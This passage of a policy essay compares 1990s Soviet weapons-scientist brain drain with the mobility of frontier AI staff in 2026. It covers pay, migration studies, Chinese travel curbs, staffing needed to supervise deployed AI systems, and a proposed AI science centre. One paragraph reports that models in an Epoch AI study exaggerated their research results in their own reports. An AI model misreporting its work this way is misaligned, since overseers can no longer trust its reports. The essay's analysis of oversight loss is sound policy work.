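A group that had stolen a model and found chips to run it would still want people who knew how to improve it. In the 1990s, weapons expertise was cheap in Russia. Salaries at the warhead laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 averaged about $30 a month in 1996, and sometimes went unpaid. By contrast, Anthropic's average compensation cost is $106,920 per employee per month, according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*.

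| | Soviet weapons scientists, 1990s | Frontier AI staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Often under $50 a month, and late | Often more than $1 million a year |
| Employer | The state | Mostly private companies |
| Travel | Fences and permits until the late 1980s, police checks afterwards | Free in most countries, with official approval required for some staff in China |
| Lawful buyers for their skills | Few | Companies and universities in many countries |
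| Proof of ability | Mostly secret work | Published papers and well-known products |
| What a buyer also needed | Fissile material and factories | Chips and electricity |

AI staff have much less financial motive to sell what they know than Soviet scientists had, but many more opportunities. Russian police could stop 64 missile engineers at a Moscow airport because a group that size bound for North Korea stood out. An AI engineer flying to Singapore looks like any other business traveller, and taking a job there usually breaks no law.

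### Where AI researchers work and move

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in Britain. The figures exclude China. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The country's net gain, as a 12-month average, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26 in 2025.

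Most Chinese AI researchers already in the United States seem to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. On average, just over 2 percent left each year.

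Even a few departures can matter. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download.

*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, a study of the Chinese developer published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, seems to point the other way. Johnston and Zegart looked up the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had worked only in China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China.

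Because of how they chose their samples, neither study gives the rate at which Chinese researchers in general go home. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and looked at who had left, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers and looked at where they had been before.

China also trains many more researchers than it used to. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from The Economist showing that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. A breakdown in China would therefore affect a much larger share of the world's AI expertise than it would have in 2019.

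### Pay and loyalty

Competition for the best-known researchers has pushed their pay far above that of other engineers. OpenAI pays its workers an average of $1.5 million in stock-based compensation, the highest figure for any technology startup in history, according to Fore (2026). CTech, an Israeli business news site, reports that Meta offered some recruits packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a few cases as much as $1 billion.

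High pay does not guarantee that researchers will stay. One researcher Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after a year. Others leave on principle. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes the public alarm after an Anthropic researcher quit and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives".

Much of an AI engineer's pay comes as shares, which could become worthless if the company failed or the stock market closed. An engineer who had borrowed against his shares might be left with serious debt. But unlike most Soviet warhead designers, he would still have skills that employers abroad wanted.

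Averages also obscure the people who never had such packages. Data centre technicians, security guards and contractors may have access to valuable equipment or systems, and would have much less to live on if their wages stopped. They resemble Leonid Smirnov, the Podolsk worker who stole uranium after inflation destroyed the value of his salary, more closely than star researchers do.

### Trade secrets and lawful moves

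Governments can punish someone for taking an employer's files to a new job, but policing what that person remembers is much harder. Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher, openly moved to the Chinese company Tencent as its chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA. He would have brought his experience with him, which is normally what a new employer pays for.

Prosecutors have a better chance of a conviction when a thief leaves a record. In 2024 they charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with uploading confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. If he had memorized a few useful results instead, the law might still have applied, but prosecutors would have had much less evidence to show the jury.

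The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes Silicon Valley's fear of Chinese spying as "not unfounded". Matt Sheehan, who wrote the study of the 100 researchers with Sophie Zhuang, told KrASIA that nobody can know what share of people are spying. He and Zhuang note that many earlier American cases against Chinese researchers did not hold up when investigated. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt racially profiled by the US government. Careless prosecutions can therefore drive away the people whose knowledge a government wants to keep.

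### China's limits on travel

China has begun to restrict its AI experts' travel directly. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that people doing strategically important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Some also had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. China already limited travel by nuclear scientists, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*.

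The government took several other steps in 2026:

- In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, and barred the company's co-founders from leaving the country, as Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, recounts.
- From July, new investment rules restricted sending technical staff to work abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.
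- On 15 September, rules took effect that bar citizens from leaving if officials consider them a threat to the security of national technology (BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026)).
- Later that month, officials told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, adds that this is not a blanket ban and that it may not apply to every restricted person's family.

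Most of the details about individual companies and families come from anonymous sources, but the September rules are public. The treatment of families resembles Soviet practice in the closed cities, where relatives had to stay behind when one family member travelled. China's version is much milder, because AI staff live in ordinary cities and can still get permission to travel.

The travel limits may also persuade some people to leave sooner. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites Bloomberg's conclusion that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Damien Ma, director of the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, said "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

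Travel limits, like the Soviet controls, depend on a government that can watch its borders. If that government broke down, the limits would stop working just when people had the strongest reasons to leave.

### If the host country failed

If the United States became unsafe, many of its AI researchers could leave quickly. In the 2019 data that Sheehan and Zhuang used, only 31 percent of the leading researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in the United States. Another 27 percent earned it in China, and 11 percent each in Europe and India. Many probably have relatives abroad, speak another country's language and perhaps hold its passport, whereas few Soviet weapons scientists had anywhere comparable to go.

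Most AI researchers and engineers would probably look for ordinary jobs in other rich countries, as the Soviet scientists who emigrated did. But those countries might not have enough jobs. If a tenth of the American group in Stanford HAI's data moved to Canada, Canada's group of 31,450 would grow by 70 percent. Soviet mathematicians crowded some fields in the United States in the 1990s, and a sudden influx of AI researchers could do the same on a larger scale. If jobs were scarce, a developer that skipped safety tests might find skilled people willing to work for it.

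Experts would help a developer most if it already had chips. They could share knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments had failed elsewhere and how to rescue a failing training run. Officials would have trouble spotting the danger, since the employer might be a lawful company in a friendly country rather than a weapons program in a hostile one.

AI engineers at private companies would not immediately lose their pay if the government stopped paying its own staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. At Kabir's figure of $1.7 billion a quarter for staff, that would cover salaries for about 19 years. In practice the money would run out much sooner, because Anthropic has also committed to spending about $800 billion on compute. The cash would also be of little use if the banks had closed or the currency had collapsed.

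A government in trouble might close its borders to keep its AI experts in. They could still work for foreign clients over the internet, because almost all AI research is done on computers. A remote AI engineer can work directly on a client's code and chips, whereas remote advisers to weapons programs could not watch technicians handle the equipment. Cutting the internet would prevent this work, but it would also lock out anyone trying to supervise the country's AI systems from abroad. An armed faction could also force the trapped engineers to work for it.

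### Losing the people who supervise AI systems

Departures create a second danger, even if everyone who leaves finds a respectable job. A deployed AI system needs people to read its logs, investigate strange behaviour, block misuse and change or retrain the model. If those people leave while the system keeps running, there may be no one left to correct it.

The number of essential people can be small. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people on watch at all times takes:

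2 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8.4 full-time staff

That means at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. A company with 12 such specialists would fall below the minimum if four left. Those with the best offers or a home in another country would probably leave first. New staff could not easily replace them, because much of the work depends on knowing how a particular model usually behaves.

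If an AI company failed in a stable country, competitors would probably hire its best researchers within weeks, which would keep their skills away from reckless developers. But the competitors would have no duty to look after the failed company's models. A court or regulator might need to pay a few supervisors to stay until the service had a new owner or had shut down safely.

### A science centre for AI

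Governments could set up an AI version of the Moscow science centre, which paid weapons scientists for civilian research. Small grants can work when wages have collapsed, as George Soros's $500 payments did for many Soviet researchers outside Moscow. But AI staff today are more like the scientists in Moscow, who had other options. Even $700 a month, the usual maximum for the centre's grants, would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's average monthly cost per employee.

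Matching their pay would be expensive. At the third-quarter rate, a year's compensation for Anthropic's staff alone is $6.8 billion, 17 times the $400 million that Congress first allowed for Nunn-Lugar. An AI science centre on that model makes sense only if the whole industry has collapsed and other employers have stopped competing for these people. If engineers would then stay for $5,000 a month, paying 5,000 of them would cost $300 million a year, which a group of governments could afford.

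Choosing those 5,000 would be difficult. The American programs in Russia spent much of their money on people without relevant skills, partly because they relied on applicants' own descriptions. An AI centre could not support everyone who had published a paper, so it should begin with the people who supervise running systems or have access to the weights of the most capable models, followed by those who know how to train such models. This last group may be fairly small, since only 31 of DeepSeek's 356 authors worked on all seven papers that Johnston and Zegart studied.

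Author lists on papers would miss most security staff, so organizers would also need payroll and access records. Companies would have to deposit the records somewhere safe before a crisis and keep them secret, since a recruiter or spy would find them just as useful.

The centre should also pay some people to do the jobs they already have. Research grants would do little for security at an AI company if the people guarding its models were still unpaid, just as new alarms did little at Russian sites where unpaid guards had left their posts.

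Several governments shared the cost of the Moscow centre. European and Asian governments could finance a similar centre for the United States if they were not also in crisis. American politicians would find it harder to support one for China, because the recipients might continue to improve Chinese models, just as some Russian scientists took Western grants while working on warheads. Surviving AI companies would have money, but would probably prefer to hire the best people. A levy on the industry, collected in advance and held in several countries, would be more dependable.

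### Whether people will stay a bottleneck

All these plans assume that developers need scarce human experts, but developers need them less than they did a year ago. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March.

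Those figures still leave a lot of work for people. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks in a row, each with a 46 percent chance of success. If the chances are independent, an agent would finish the whole project unaided only:

0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02, or 2 percent of the time

The true figure may be higher, because real agents can retry and some projects contain easier tasks. But the calculation shows why agents that complete nearly half the tasks would not necessarily replace half the researchers.

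Some capable models still fail at harder research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' reports also exaggerated the results, and a developer without experienced staff might have believed them.

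People will probably be needed for some time to choose research directions and check results, though AI's rapid gains on shorter tasks make it hard to say how long. Companies have a strong reason to keep automating. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Automation can move skill from people to model weights. When an engineer works with an AI agent, he corrects its mistakes and approves or rejects its plans. The company can record these decisions and train its next model to make similar ones. The model may then pick up judgement that the engineer never wrote down, and retain it after he leaves.

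If an AI model could do most of a researcher's work, custody of its weights would become more important and travel limits less useful. In 1992, North Korea needed dozens of missile engineers and had to get them past the airport police. Someone who copied such a model could run many instances of it, limited mainly by the number of chips available. That danger would remain even if a science centre paid every former employee to stay in the country.

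Automation would also leave fewer people supervising more work. If ten engineers oversaw agents doing the work of a thousand, a collapse that drove those ten away could leave the agents running with no one who understood them well enough to correct them.
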